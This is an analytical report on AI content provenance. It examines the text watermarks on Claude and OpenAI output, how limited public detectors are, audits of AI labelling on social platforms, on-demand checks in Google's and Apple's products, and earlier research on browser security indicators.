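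Nearly four months after the announcement, there is no public detector for Claude's text. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* described detection as being in "private preview" in early December 2026. Regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups may apply for access. Selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the law may also apply. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) also reported on 20 November that most people couldn't test for the mark.

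Anthropic has expanded watermarking much faster than watermark detection. It now lists 19 models with text watermarks, including several released long before August. Six of the older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's word choices vary.

Researchers with access to the private preview could answer some of the questions that Nemecek and colleagues raised in September. They could, for example, measure how often the detector flags human writing that Claude has edited. They still couldn't compare Claude's answers with the watermark on and off, or find out how many keys exist.

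Anthropic offers the public a tool for checking files, but people could easily misunderstand what it covers. The tool's page, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, explains that it reads only Content Credentials and does not check text. Someone who uploads a picture from Claude may get a useful answer, but they can't paste in a suspicious letter to check it.

### OpenAI's text watermark in the EU

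OpenAI built a text watermark years before it released one. In August 2024 it confirmed that the system existed and explained why it was reluctant to release it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024). It considered the watermark "trivial" to get around, and worried about unfairness to people who use ChatGPT to improve their English and about the number of false positives if people tested large volumes of text.

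On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would begin marking text in the EU after all. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents this as a response to the AI Act and still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The new system, textGrain, also puts a statistical pattern in the model's word choices. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to introduce it over the following weeks for eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Outside the EU, ChatGPT's text would stay unmarked by default, but developers anywhere could switch on the watermark for certain models.

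In OpenAI's tests on psychology texts, the detector caught about 80 per cent of marked passages at 200 tokens and about 95 per cent at 400, with a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Detection rates for mathematics were "substantially lower", as expected when the model has less choice of words. Ordinary editing or deliberate removal can also erase marks of every kind.

OpenAI's figures are about twice as high as those of Nemecek and colleagues at 200 tokens, but the two teams used different models, texts and detectors, so this doesn't show that textGrain is twice as good as SynthID-Text. OpenAI says that textGrain matched or outperformed the other methods it tested, including SynthID for text, but its announcement gave no figures for those comparisons. The company plans to add detail to its technical report and release the technology as open source. Outsiders could then test the method,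 but they would still need access to OpenAI's own detector to test the deployed system.

Researchers and expert organisations can apply for access to OpenAI's detector, and OpenAI decides case by case. The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and doesn't reveal the user or the conversation. A reader in Paris may therefore receive watermarked text from ChatGPT but have no public tool to check it, as is also the case for readers of Claude's text.

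### Public detectors for pictures, audio and video

Checking is easier for other media, but the first broad survey found many gaps. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, worked with the human rights organisation WITNESS to look for detectors from thirteen companies: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Grok, Midjourney, Mistral, HeyGen, Synthesia, ElevenLabs, Suno and TikTok. All had enough traffic to meet the threshold in California's new AI transparency law. Indicator left out Anthropic because its models don't generate photorealistic images or video.

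Seven of the thirteen companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector, even though laws in California and the EU had just introduced duties to make AI content detectable. Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests in all. Only one of the companies with a detector had a tool that correctly identified every image from its own generator. This task was fairly easy, since each company controls both the mark and the detector. The result doesn't show whether the other detectors missed a few images or most of them, so users can't tell from it how far to trust any particular tool.

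A month earlier, Reuters had found that Meta's detector often missed cropped images. Vyas and Davis (2026), in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*, tested the tool in the week Meta previewed it alongside a new image generator, Muse Image. They made 40 pictures with the generator and uploaded them to the detector, which recognised all 40, according to GDN Online's copy of the story. After the reporters cropped the pictures to between a third and a half of their original size, the detector missed 22 of them (55 per cent).

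The test used only 40 pictures, so the true failure rate for crops like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 70 per cent. Even the lower figure would be a problem, because people often crop pictures before posting them. In University at Buffalo's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own* (2026), Siwei Lyu, a researcher who spoke to Reuters but had not tested Meta's tool, said that cropping, resizing, heavy compression and editing may make watermark detection less effective, depending on the design. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that its watermark should survive common edits, though heavy cropping might destroy the signal. The reporters removed at least half of each picture, so their result is consistent with Meta's reply. But a user who uploads a cropped picture may not know how much of the original is missing.

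### Many detectors for one unknown file

Each of these tools checks only for particular companies' content, while the person with the file usually wants to know whether any AI made it. Suppose the news editor with the photograph of a flooded street finds no manifest and decides to look for a watermark. The EBU (2026), the European association of public broadcasters, reviewed the main options over the summer. The table combines its findings with the companies' own descriptions.

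| Company | What a user can upload | What the tool looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, audio, video | SynthID marks from Google and some partners |
| OpenAI | Images, audio | OpenAI's Content Credentials and SynthID marks |
| Meta | Images, audio, video | Meta's own watermark, Content Seal |
| TikTok | Images, video | Credentials and watermarks from ByteDance's tools, such as CapCut |
| Anthropic | Files | Claude's Content Credentials only |

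Google's detector covers content from Google and its partners, although the EBU describes it as limited to Google's own. Google has put the detector in its Gemini assistant, Chrome and Search. An editor checking for watermarks still has at least four sites to try, with different limits on file types and sizes. OpenAI's checker doesn't accept videos, even those made with OpenAI's tools. The EBU reports that some journalists upload screenshots from such videos instead.

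The editor could spend perhaps ten minutes getting four negative results and still not know whether a person took the photograph. The image might come from a company without a public detector or from a model that adds no watermark, or it might have lost its watermark after it was generated.

The wording of a result can mislead. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the documentation for its automated checking service, explains that an image with a valid credential from another company's AI generator gets the result "not detected". The response may still name the other company in a separate field, but software that reads only the main result will miss the information an editor needs. The service also reports credentials and watermarks separately, so an image can pass one test and fail the other.

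Sending a file to every detector at once would be convenient, but it would increase the risk of a false positive. With ten independent detectors, each with a 1 per cent false positive rate, an unmarked text would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. Indicator counts 82 companies that agreed to build a detector under the relevant section of the EU's code of practice. If they all offered text detectors with that error rate, the chance would be about 56 per cent. A shared service would therefore need a much stricter threshold for each detector, which would make it miss more short watermarked texts.

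In May, the European Commission (2026) published a study that included interoperability among its requirements for marking AI text. It defined this as how feasible it is to have a unified approach to detection that works with any provider or technology. No unified detection service exists for text. Nemecek and colleagues note that each provider uses its own scheme and keys, and that nobody has settled how to check a text that has passed through two companies' models. Among other changes, they propose a common way to submit texts, which wouldn't require companies to share their keys.

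Detectors that don't rely on watermarks could work on video from more companies' generators. NVIDIA's Synthetic Video Detector, for example, looks for statistical traces that AI generators tend to leave in video. NVIDIA intends it for broadcasters, news agencies and moderators, and offers the public only a demonstration. The EBU had mixed results with the demonstration, which doesn't work on text, audio or still pictures.

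### Why companies restrict access

Companies have good reason to keep their keys secret, since a leaked key could let someone forge the watermark. A forger could, for example, add the watermark to a genuine photograph of police violence so that a detector would attribute it to an AI generator.

Keeping the key secret isn't enough if anyone can use the detector without limit. Somebody who wants to pass off an AI text as their own could change a few words, test it again and repeat until the detector finds nothing. OpenAI forbids users of its image and audio detection service from querying it repeatedly to reverse-engineer, remove or evade a watermark, and it sets strict rate limits to protect against misuse. These limits can also hinder legitimate checking. A platform that wanted to test every upload by default would have to apply for a higher limit, and OpenAI considers each application individually.

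But attackers could probe an image detector in the same way, and OpenAI opened that one to the public. OpenAI gives a different reason for keeping its text detector off the public web: "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". This is more persuasive, since text carries a weaker signal and a teacher or employer might treat a flag as proof. But it doesn't justify withholding the error rates. People who receive a result secondhand need those rates to judge it, and publishing them would reveal nothing about the key.

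Detection doesn't technically require a secret key. Nemecek and colleagues point to experimental watermarks that anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a private key can create, as with a digital signature. This would address forgery, but it would also let attackers test their edits privately as often as they liked. Companies could instead give only accredited outsiders a detector that returns a score, so that those outsiders could measure its errors.

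Currently, a person who disputes a result has to rely on the company that produced it. Educational organisations can apply for access to Claude's detector, but students are not on Anthropic's list of eligible applicants. A university could therefore question a student about a flagged essay even though the student cannot run the same test or find out how often it is wrong.

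## What social platforms do with signals when content is uploaded

Most people see AI-generated pictures and videos on social platforms, which show them a copy of the original file. The platform therefore controls whether the copy keeps the signal, whether anything checks it and whether viewers see the result. Since October 2025, journalists and researchers have tested several platforms by uploading AI-generated files and looking for labels. The platforms failed to label many of the files, including some made with the platform companies' own AI tools.

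### One video's route through an upload

The Content Credential that a generation tool adds to a video can disappear before the video reaches the platform. Mantzarlis (2025) found in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* that merely saving an AI-generated video on a laptop before uploading it removed the metadata that many platforms rely on.

When a video arrives, the platform's software may look for a C2PA manifest, ordinary metadata, both or neither. The platform then re-encodes the video, making new, usually smaller copies to suit different screens and connections. These copies have no metadata unless the software transfers it. Transferring the manifest isn't enough to keep the credential valid, because the re-encoded video no longer matches the hash in the manifest. The platform also has to sign a new manifest that refers to the old one. A watermark is more likely than metadata to survive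 re-encoding.

Finally, the platform stores the copies and shows the post with or without an AI label. The label is normally an entry in the platform's own database, so a platform can strip all the metadata from a video and still label it correctly if its software read the metadata first. Viewers on that platform then learn that AI made the video, but if someone downloads it and posts it elsewhere, the new upload lacks the credential.

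A platform can also read a signal without showing it to users. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helped develop C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. California will require large platforms to show such information from 2027.

### The first tests, in October 2025

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested whether platforms kept a video's credential and told viewers about it. The reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora app, confirmed that its credential named OpenAI and identified it as AI-generated, and posted the video to eight platforms with the default settings. None of the platforms kept the credential or let users see it. Only YouTube gave any notice, and viewers had to open the video's description to find it. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't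 mention AI.

A single video can't show how often a platform fails. The eight platforms had also made different promises. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video but failed to do so. Meta and Pinterest had promised such labels only for images, and Snapchat had no apparent ties to the standard. Google replied that adoption would take time.

Later that month Indicator published a much larger test. Over three weeks it put up 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them (33 per cent). Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 per cent. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos.

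Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators. This is harder to excuse than missing another company's content, because each company knows what its own generator writes into a file. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress.

When TikTok (2024) announced its use of Content Credentials, it said that automatic labels might increase only gradually, since its software could recognise only files that had credentials. That doesn't explain the Washington Post's result, because the Sora video had credentials.

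*Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (Kuipers, 2025) also suggests that TikTok rarely applied labels itself. Kuipers collected more than 12,000 TikTok and YouTube Shorts videos with AI-related hashtags. Creators had added most of the TikTok labels, and TikTok seemed to have applied very few. YouTube's labels were more common, but most were in the expanded description, and many were on videos that didn't need one under YouTube's rules.

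### Why platforms miss files that have signals

Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14 per cent) and was the only platform that hadn't improved since October.

IPTC's analysis of these results explains much of the pattern. All three companies use Digital Source Type, IPTC's standard vocabulary for how a picture was made, which includes a term for AI generation. Meta puts the term in a file's ordinary metadata, while OpenAI and Google put it inside a C2PA manifest. OpenAI and Google also follow different versions of the C2PA specification, and some software can read only one of them.

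LinkedIn read manifests but not the ordinary field, so it labelled everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. Pinterest checked both but couldn't interpret Google's more complex manifests, so it labelled OpenAI's and Meta's files but not Google's. Each platform recognised two of the three generators, which is why both scored 67 per cent.

This also makes the scores less informative than the number of files suggests. If half the files had come from Meta, LinkedIn would have scored 50 per cent with the same software. When a platform treats every file from a generator alike, testing 200 files from three companies provides little more information than testing one from each.

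Instagram appeared to read the ordinary metadata field but not manifests, so it should at least have recognised Meta's images. But if about a third of the 105 images came from Meta, Instagram labelled no more than 15 of roughly 35. The choice of metadata field can't explain why the others went unlabelled. The device used for uploading may be part of the reason, since Indicator found that it also affected the results.

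IPTC recommends that generators write the term in both the manifest and the ordinary field. In the March test, this would probably have raised LinkedIn's and Pinterest's rates to nearly 100 per cent without any change to their software, because LinkedIn could have read a manifest in Meta's files and Pinterest could have read the ordinary field in Google's. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet Indicator found no Content Credentials on files from meta.ai.

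A platform that implements C2PA also has to keep up with the versions that generators use. Pinterest had implemented it and still missed Google's files. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA immediately and need only the will, but that slightly understates the work involved.

### The September 2026 audit

In a newer test covering more generators, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools could make only one or the other, which left 17 files. On 21 September, the researchers used an empty account to post all 17 to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos to YouTube, for a total of 59 uploads. They looked for automatic labels 24 hours later.

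The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 (61 per cent). The researchers had checked which signals each file contained before uploading it, so files with a working Content Credential can be separated from the rest.

| Platform | Labelled, with a working credential | Labelled, other files | Labelled, all files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 11 of 11 | 3 of 6 | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 7 of 11 | 3 of 6 | 10 of 17 |
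| X | 7 of 11 | 0 of 6 | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 8 |
| **Total** | **28 of 38** | **8 of 21** | **36 of 59** |

Instagram's perfect score on files with credentials suggests that Meta has closed the gap that IPTC identified in March. But six of Instagram's 14 labels, and one of YouTube's five, apparently appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. Without those seven, the total falls to 29 of 59 (49 per cent), and Instagram's share falls to 8 of 17.

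All four platforms now recognised their own companies' output. Instagram labelled the image from Meta AI, TikTok labelled both files from CapCut, X labelled both from Grok and YouTube labelled the video from Gemini. These were only six uploads, but the result is a clear improvement on Indicator's first audit.

The platforms did worse with other companies' files. TikTok missed both of OpenAI's, although each had a working credential, and YouTube missed the videos from OpenAI and Grok. Four months earlier, YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* had promised a permanent label on videos whose C2PA metadata showed they were entirely AI-generated, but that label depends on the software recognising the metadata.

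YouTube also labelled a video from the generator Luma that had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal. YouTube had introduced its own detection system in May, which may be how it recognised the video. X labelled every file from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and Runway and none from the other six tools. It doesn't disclose how it detects AI content.

Before deleting the posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded the files wherever the platforms allowed it and tested them again. Most of the original metadata and credentials were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect the signals they check for. So someone who downloads a Gemini video from TikTok may still be able to check it with Google's detector, even though its credential is missing.

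TikTok was the only platform that consistently added its own credential to downloaded files, as it had promised in 2024. It has also started adding an invisible watermark to content from its own AI tools and to files that arrive with Content Credentials, according to TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025). Only TikTok can read this watermark, so it can help TikTok recognise a re-uploaded video, but Instagram or a newsroom can't use it.

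### Posts from ordinary users

Most of the generators in these upload tests add signals to their output, and the testers did not remove them. A hoaxer could use a tool that adds no signals, or strip the signals before posting, so platforms would presumably label fewer hoaxes than these tests suggest.

Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also studied posts by other people. In late August 2026 they collected 10,722 posts, mostly by searching for terms such as "war", "storm" and "politician", and examined a random sample of 500. They counted a post as a deepfake if it was generated or manipulated, looked realistic and could pass for authentic. Among the 400 posts from searches on risky topics, they found 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33 per cent) had an AI label. The paper's abstract describes these labels as applied by platforms, but the count seems to include labels from creators too.

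With only 43 deepfakes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 47 per cent. The researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts where they saw no clear signs had AI labels. Those labels may have been mistakes, or the platform may have correctly labelled the posts using metadata the researchers couldn't see.

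The unlabelled posts were widely viewed. Deepfakes in the sample with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views. The median is this high partly because the researchers collected posts that the platforms were recommending, so it doesn't describe a typical deepfake.

AI labels were much more common on posts found by searching for terms such as "aigenerated". People who use those terms are open about using AI, and many probably label their own posts. Across the whole collection, creators had added about 40 per cent of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok.

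Disclosure in advertising may be even rarer. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a study by Resemble AI, a company that sells deepfake detection. Resemble AI examined Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands and flagged about one file in 11 as containing AI media. Only two of the 3,379 flagged files disclosed it.

The exact figure depends on how accurate Resemble AI's detector is. If it flagged one in 11 files, there were about 37,000 in total, so a 5 per cent false-positive rate could account for more than half of the flags. But two disclosures among the remaining 1,500 or so would still be very few.

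### Real photographs with AI labels

Platforms have good reason to be cautious about automatic labels, because they sometimes apply them to real photographs. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta had labeled their pictures "Made with AI". Some had only retouched a photograph with editing software, which then added a standard AI marker to the file. Meta's software read the marker correctly, but the label implied that AI had made the whole picture. Meta later changed the wording to "AI info", which is less misleading but also less informative.

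Detection systems that analyze the picture itself can also wrongly flag photographs made and edited without AI. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) reported in August that systems on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Substack were wrongly flagging work by people who pride themselves on not using AI. It isn't clear how common this is, but even a low error rate would affect many people.

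None of the upload tests measured this kind of error, because the testers uploaded only AI-generated files. A platform that put an AI label on every post would have scored 100 per cent in all of them. Future audits should include genuine photographs, both untouched and lightly edited, so that platforms can't improve their scores just by labelling more posts.

Creators have often had no way to challenge a wrong label. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues studied the policies of 40 platforms as they stood in spring 2025 (*Governance of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal when their human-made work was mislabelled as AI.

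Some larger platforms have since added ways to contest labels. YouTube lets creators change a label that its detection system applied, unless the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or has C2PA metadata showing that it is fully AI-generated. This distinction is sensible because a signed record is better evidence than a classifier's estimate. But a dishonest creator can remove a correct label if neither exception applies.

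X is testing labels that explain why its system flagged a post, which should make mistakes easier to dispute. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X also hopes to use creators' objections to train the system.

Mistakes will soon matter more on Instagram. On 2 December 2026, it announced that it would stop recommending people who don't label realistic AI images and videos, according to *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026). As recently as August, its labelling rule covered realistic video and audio but not images. Instagram acknowledges that its systems may make mistakes and lets creators request a review, but a photographer whose work it wrongly flags could lose much of their audience while waiting. On YouTube, by contrast, a label alone doesn't affect how a video is recommended or whether it can earn money.

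### Billions of labels, but no total

Platforms report very large numbers of AI labels. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that users saw them on more than 360 million items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram during 29 days in October 2024. TikTok's running total of AI-labeled content rose from 1.3 billion videos in November 2025 to more than 3 billion items by July 2026.

These numbers show that platforms can apply labels on a huge scale, but not how much AI content they miss. Three billion could be most of the AI-generated videos on TikTok or a small fraction of them. TikTok's total also combines labels from creators with those it applied automatically, so it doesn't show how well the automatic checks work. An EU database of platforms' moderation decisions can't provide the missing figures, because Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to search it for labelling decisions.

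In July 2026, TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee. C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok would contribute to the standard's technical development and help other platforms adopt it. TikTok also plans to test tools that detect AI-generated spam accounts and to add a guide to AI content inside the app, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). These steps are useful, but none of them would let outsiders see what share of AI videos TikTok labels.

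TikTok could answer part of that question from its own records by taking a random sample of uploads, counting how many arrived with a readable AI signal, and publishing the share of those it labelled. Human reviewers would still need to check the videos that arrived without a signal, and they would miss some of the best fakes, as Rijsbosch and colleagues probably did.

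## Browsers, search engines and phones that check only when asked

Viewers can still check an AI picture that a platform has left unlabelled, and Google made this much easier during 2026. Chrome, Google Search and the Gemini assistant can all check for a SynthID watermark, but only when a user asks them to, and very few users do.

### How many actions a check takes

A reader who finds the picture of the flooded street on a web page in Chrome can select or circle it, which opens it in a side panel, and type a question such as "Is this made with AI?" Weatherbed (2026) described these steps in *Google is trying to make deepfake detection more accessible for everyone* when Google announced the feature. Search Engine Journal lists three ways to ask the same question in Google Search: Lens, which searches with a picture; AI Mode, which answers in conversation; and Circle to Search, which works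 on whatever an Android phone is displaying. Gemini users upload the picture and ask about it, as Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains.

The table gives the minimum number of actions each route requires. The count includes opening the tool where that is a separate step, but not reading the answer.

| Route | What the person does | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Circle the picture, ask | 2 |
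| Search, with Lens | Open Lens, select the picture, ask | 3 |
| Gemini app | Save the picture, open the app, upload, ask | 4 |
| SynthID Detector website | Save the picture, open the site, sign in, upload | 4 |
| Browser extension for Content Credentials | Click the badge, if one appears | 1, after installing it |

Two actions is not much work for someone who already suspects the picture and knows that Chrome can check it.

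How a person copies the picture can also affect the result. Someone who sees the flood in a phone app may find it easiest to upload a screenshot to Gemini. The screenshot will probably keep the watermark but lose any Content Credential.

Browser extensions need the least effort, and Adobe released one for Chrome in 2024. But an extension can read only the credentials that a website has kept, and none of the eight platforms in the Washington Post's test kept any. Extensions also can't easily add watermark checks. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the terms of Google's detector site set daily limits and forbid bulk checking by software, so an independent developer can't use the site to make Google's on-demand check run by default.

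### How far Google's rollout got

Google announced the expansion at its developer conference in May 2026. Sims (2026) reported in *Google is making AI images easier to create* that SynthID checks were already live in Search and would reach Chrome within weeks. Chrome had them by October, when Google included it in its count of daily checks. At first, the checks in Search and Chrome covered only images, while Gemini could also check video and audio.

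Support for Content Credentials was slower. Gemini began reading them in May, and Google promised that Search and Chrome would do so in the following months, but it is less clear whether they did. The difference matters to an editor with a real photograph because a SynthID check can only find evidence of AI, while a credential can show that the picture is an unaltered camera original.

Google has added more support for credentials to its phones than to its browser. The Pixel 10 supports them in its camera and Google Photos, according to Google (2025). In May the company said it would extend them to video from the Pixel 8, 9 and 10.

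Google also changed its mind about a separate website. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind told The Verge in May that the company had scrapped plans for one. Weatherbed thought the decision might annoy people who want nothing to do with generative AI, since they would have had to ask Google's AI whether a picture was made with the company's tools. On 7 October, Kohli (2026) announced a standalone site in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Visitors have to sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*).

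The site launched with support for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. ElevenLabs, an audio company that Google had named in May as a future partner, wasn't included. Google promised support for Apple "soon".

Chrome appears to be the only major browser with a built-in check for AI content. In other browsers, including Safari on an iPhone, the reader has to visit a website or install something.

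### What Apple added to the iPhone

Apple has started watermarking AI images, as Chawake (2026) reported in October in *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images*. WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026) pointed out that the iPhone has no function to detect the watermark. Apple's support page instead sends users to Google's detector site, according to *肉眼不可见：苹果iOS 27.2新增隐形水印，AI生图/修图均有迹可查* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网).

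According to the same report, Image Playground and Image Wand add the mark to pictures they create, and Clean Up, Extend and Spatial Reframing add it to photographs they alter in the Photos app. Someone who photographs a real flood and uses Clean Up to remove a litter bin may therefore produce a watermarked picture. Google's detector doesn't distinguish AI-made pictures from AI-edited ones, so a suspicious reader could easily dismiss the real flood as a fake.

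In *Camera and Photo Technologies Group Lab* (2026), a question-and-answer session for developers, Apple engineers explained that iOS 27 records in the file's metadata which AI edit someone made. The user can see this in the Photos app by opening the picture and swiping up. The metadata is more informative than the watermark but easier to lose. If a platform strips it, the remaining watermark shows that AI was involved but not how.

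In September, Apple (2026) introduced Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max meant to prove that a photograph is real. The phone keeps an unalterable version of the photograph, and a viewer can open it in Photos beside the edited picture and compare the two by eye.

Apple (2026) explains how this works on its security blog. The camera sensor signs each picture's pixel data immediately after capture, before the phone's operating system could tamper with it. Apple's servers then turn the signed data into a viewable picture, using a system that Apple says prevents even its own staff from seeing the image. The phone also collects a signed timestamp about every 15 minutes on average. It includes the latest one from before the photograph and requests another afterwards, which proves that the picture was taken between the two.

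Apple presents all this as an improvement on C2PA, whose editing records it considers vulnerable at every step of the chain. It has a point about timestamps, because it signs its own together with the image data, which should prevent the substitution that Golaszewski and colleagues carried out on C2PA files. But even a trustworthy sensor could, in principle, record an AI picture displayed on a very good screen.

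Reference Image also depends on the photographer switching the mode on before taking the picture and the viewer opening the reference version. Apple lets other developers display reference images in their apps, so a newsroom's picture desk could show them to every editor automatically. But at launch, only the main camera on two expensive phones could take reference images. The feature was unavailable in China, and people in the EU could view reference images but not capture them with the new phones.

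### One check for every 2,000 marked items

Google's figures give some idea of how rarely people use on-demand checks. By May 2026 it had put SynthID watermarks on more than 100 billion images and videos, and people had used the check in the Gemini app 50 million times, according to Tarre (2026), in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*. So:

100 billion marked items ÷ 50 million checks = 2,000 marked items per check

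This ratio is only a rough guide, partly because the two counts cover different periods. Google began watermarking in 2023 but didn't offer the check in Gemini until November 2025, when it had marked just over 20 billion items. About 80 billion of the marked items therefore came later. Counting only those gives one check per 1,600 items, which isn't very different.

A larger problem is that many of the 50 million checks were presumably of files without a SynthID watermark. People can't know beforehand which files are marked, so they also upload real photographs and pictures from other companies' generators. If half the checks were of unmarked files, there was one check of a marked file for every 4,000 marked items. Some checks will also have been repeats of the same famous picture, and the count of checks includes audio, which the 100 billion figure leaves out.

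But many marked pictures never needed checking. Somebody who asks Gemini for a birthday card already knows that AI made it. A better measure would be the share of marked pictures seen by strangers that at least one of those strangers checked, but Google doesn't publish this.

The October figures suggest that checking became more common after the rollout. Constantin reports that the total marked had passed 180 billion images and videos, and that Search, Gemini and Chrome together were handling more than a million checks a day. Between the two announcements, Google marked an average of about 570 million items a day, so there was roughly one check for every 570 new items. That is nearly three times the rate in Gemini's first months, though some of the apparent improvement may come from comparing October's checks with an average for marking over the whole summer. Even if each check had covered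 a different marked item, more than 99.8 per cent of new items would have gone unchecked.

An on-demand check also informs only the person who runs it. In the sample that Rijsbosch and colleagues studied, the median deepfake with a known view count had 160,000 views. If one viewing in every 570 led to a check, about 280 people would learn that the video was fake, and the rest would see the post without a label. One successful check at upload could have led to a label for every viewer.

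### Earlier research on browser security indicators

Browsers could check pictures by default and put a small badge on each result, but research on website security gives reason to doubt that the badge alone would achieve much. For years browsers displayed a padlock beside the address of any site with an encrypted connection. The padlock was a passive indicator, meaning it appeared without interrupting the user.

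*The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people noticed when security cues disappeared. The researchers asked 67 bank customers to carry out online banking tasks and made the site look less safe at each login. First they removed the signs of an encrypted connection, and no participant withheld a password. Next they removed the picture that each customer had chosen for the bank to show at login as a sign that the site was real. Of the 25 participants using their own accounts, 23 still entered their passwords.

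The researchers then replaced the password page with a full-page warning. This worked better, but 8 of the 22 remaining participants with their own accounts ignored it. Participants with made-up accounts took more risks throughout, so the results for people's own accounts are a better guide to real behaviour. The missing-picture test was slightly unfair because the researchers replaced the picture with a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature, though a competent fraudster could have written the same notice.

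A missing padlock is hard to notice because nothing appears on screen to draw attention to it. A missing Content Credential is hard to notice for the same reason, and harder still because nearly all pictures lack one.

*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), a later study by a team from Google, examined an indicator that was much easier to see. Chrome displayed a company's name beside the web address if the company had paid for an extended validation certificate, for which the certificate authority made additional checks on the company's legal identity. In a field experiment, the team hid the name from some Chrome users and compared their behaviour with that of those who still saw it. Most measures of behaviour didn't change. In surveys, the team also tried 14 variations on how browsers display company names and web addresses, and none significantly improved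 people's understanding of who ran a login page or whether it was secure.

The field experiment is especially persuasive because it was far larger than any earlier study of these certificates and its participants were behaving as they normally would. It couldn't show whether the name helped the few experts who looked for it, but even a user who checked the name could be misled. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained a certificate that made browsers display the same name as they did for the well-known payments company.

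Safari stopped displaying company names in 2018. In September 2019 Chrome moved them from the address bar, where they had appeared by default, to a panel that opens when the user clicks beside the address. Firefox made a similar change the following month. Chrome had meanwhile begun to mark unencrypted pages "Not secure", so that users no longer had to notice a missing padlock. In 2023 it replaced the padlock with a neutral icon, after Google found that only 11 per cent of people in a study understood precisely what the padlock meant.

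These experiments were about passwords and websites, so they don't measure how people would treat a badge on a photograph. But the bank customers had their own money at stake, and someone scrolling past a picture of a flood has less reason than they did to look for small symbols.

### The case for waiting to be asked

Privacy is the best argument for on-demand watermark checks. Google keeps the watermark's secrets on its own servers, so checking every picture by default would mean sending Google every picture a person looks at, or some substitute for it. A user who uploads one file has at least agreed to send that file. Google's detector site deletes the file after returning a result but keeps a digital fingerprint of it for 24 hours, according to Rijo. Putting the detector on every phone would avoid the uploads but remove the usage limits that protect the watermark.

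The privacy argument is much weaker for Content Credentials. Checking a signature requires no secret, so a browser could do most of the checking on the reader's computer. Browser makers would still have to decide how to check for revoked certificates, but that hardly justifies ignoring every credential on the page.

Badges would also add little clutter for now. In IPTC's July crawl, about one image in 456 had a manifest, so a browser that put a badge on only those images would rarely bother anybody. If it also reported "no credential found" on the rest, almost every image would carry a notice and people would soon stop reading them.

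Errors are a better reason to hesitate, because default checks would run many more tests. Rijo cites a study in which Google DeepMind tested a version of the image watermark for partners at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a person who scrolled past 1,000 unmarked pictures a day would see about one false AI label a day with default checks, but might use an on-demand tool for years without seeing one.

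Both on-demand and default checks can give false reassurance. A reader who uploads a fake from an unsupported generator gets the result "Watermark not detected" and may become more confident that the picture is real. The guidance on the detector site is to collect more than one piece of evidence. With default checks, many more people would see pictures without a badge, and some would presumably take them to be real. On-demand checks can at least include an explanation of what a negative result means.

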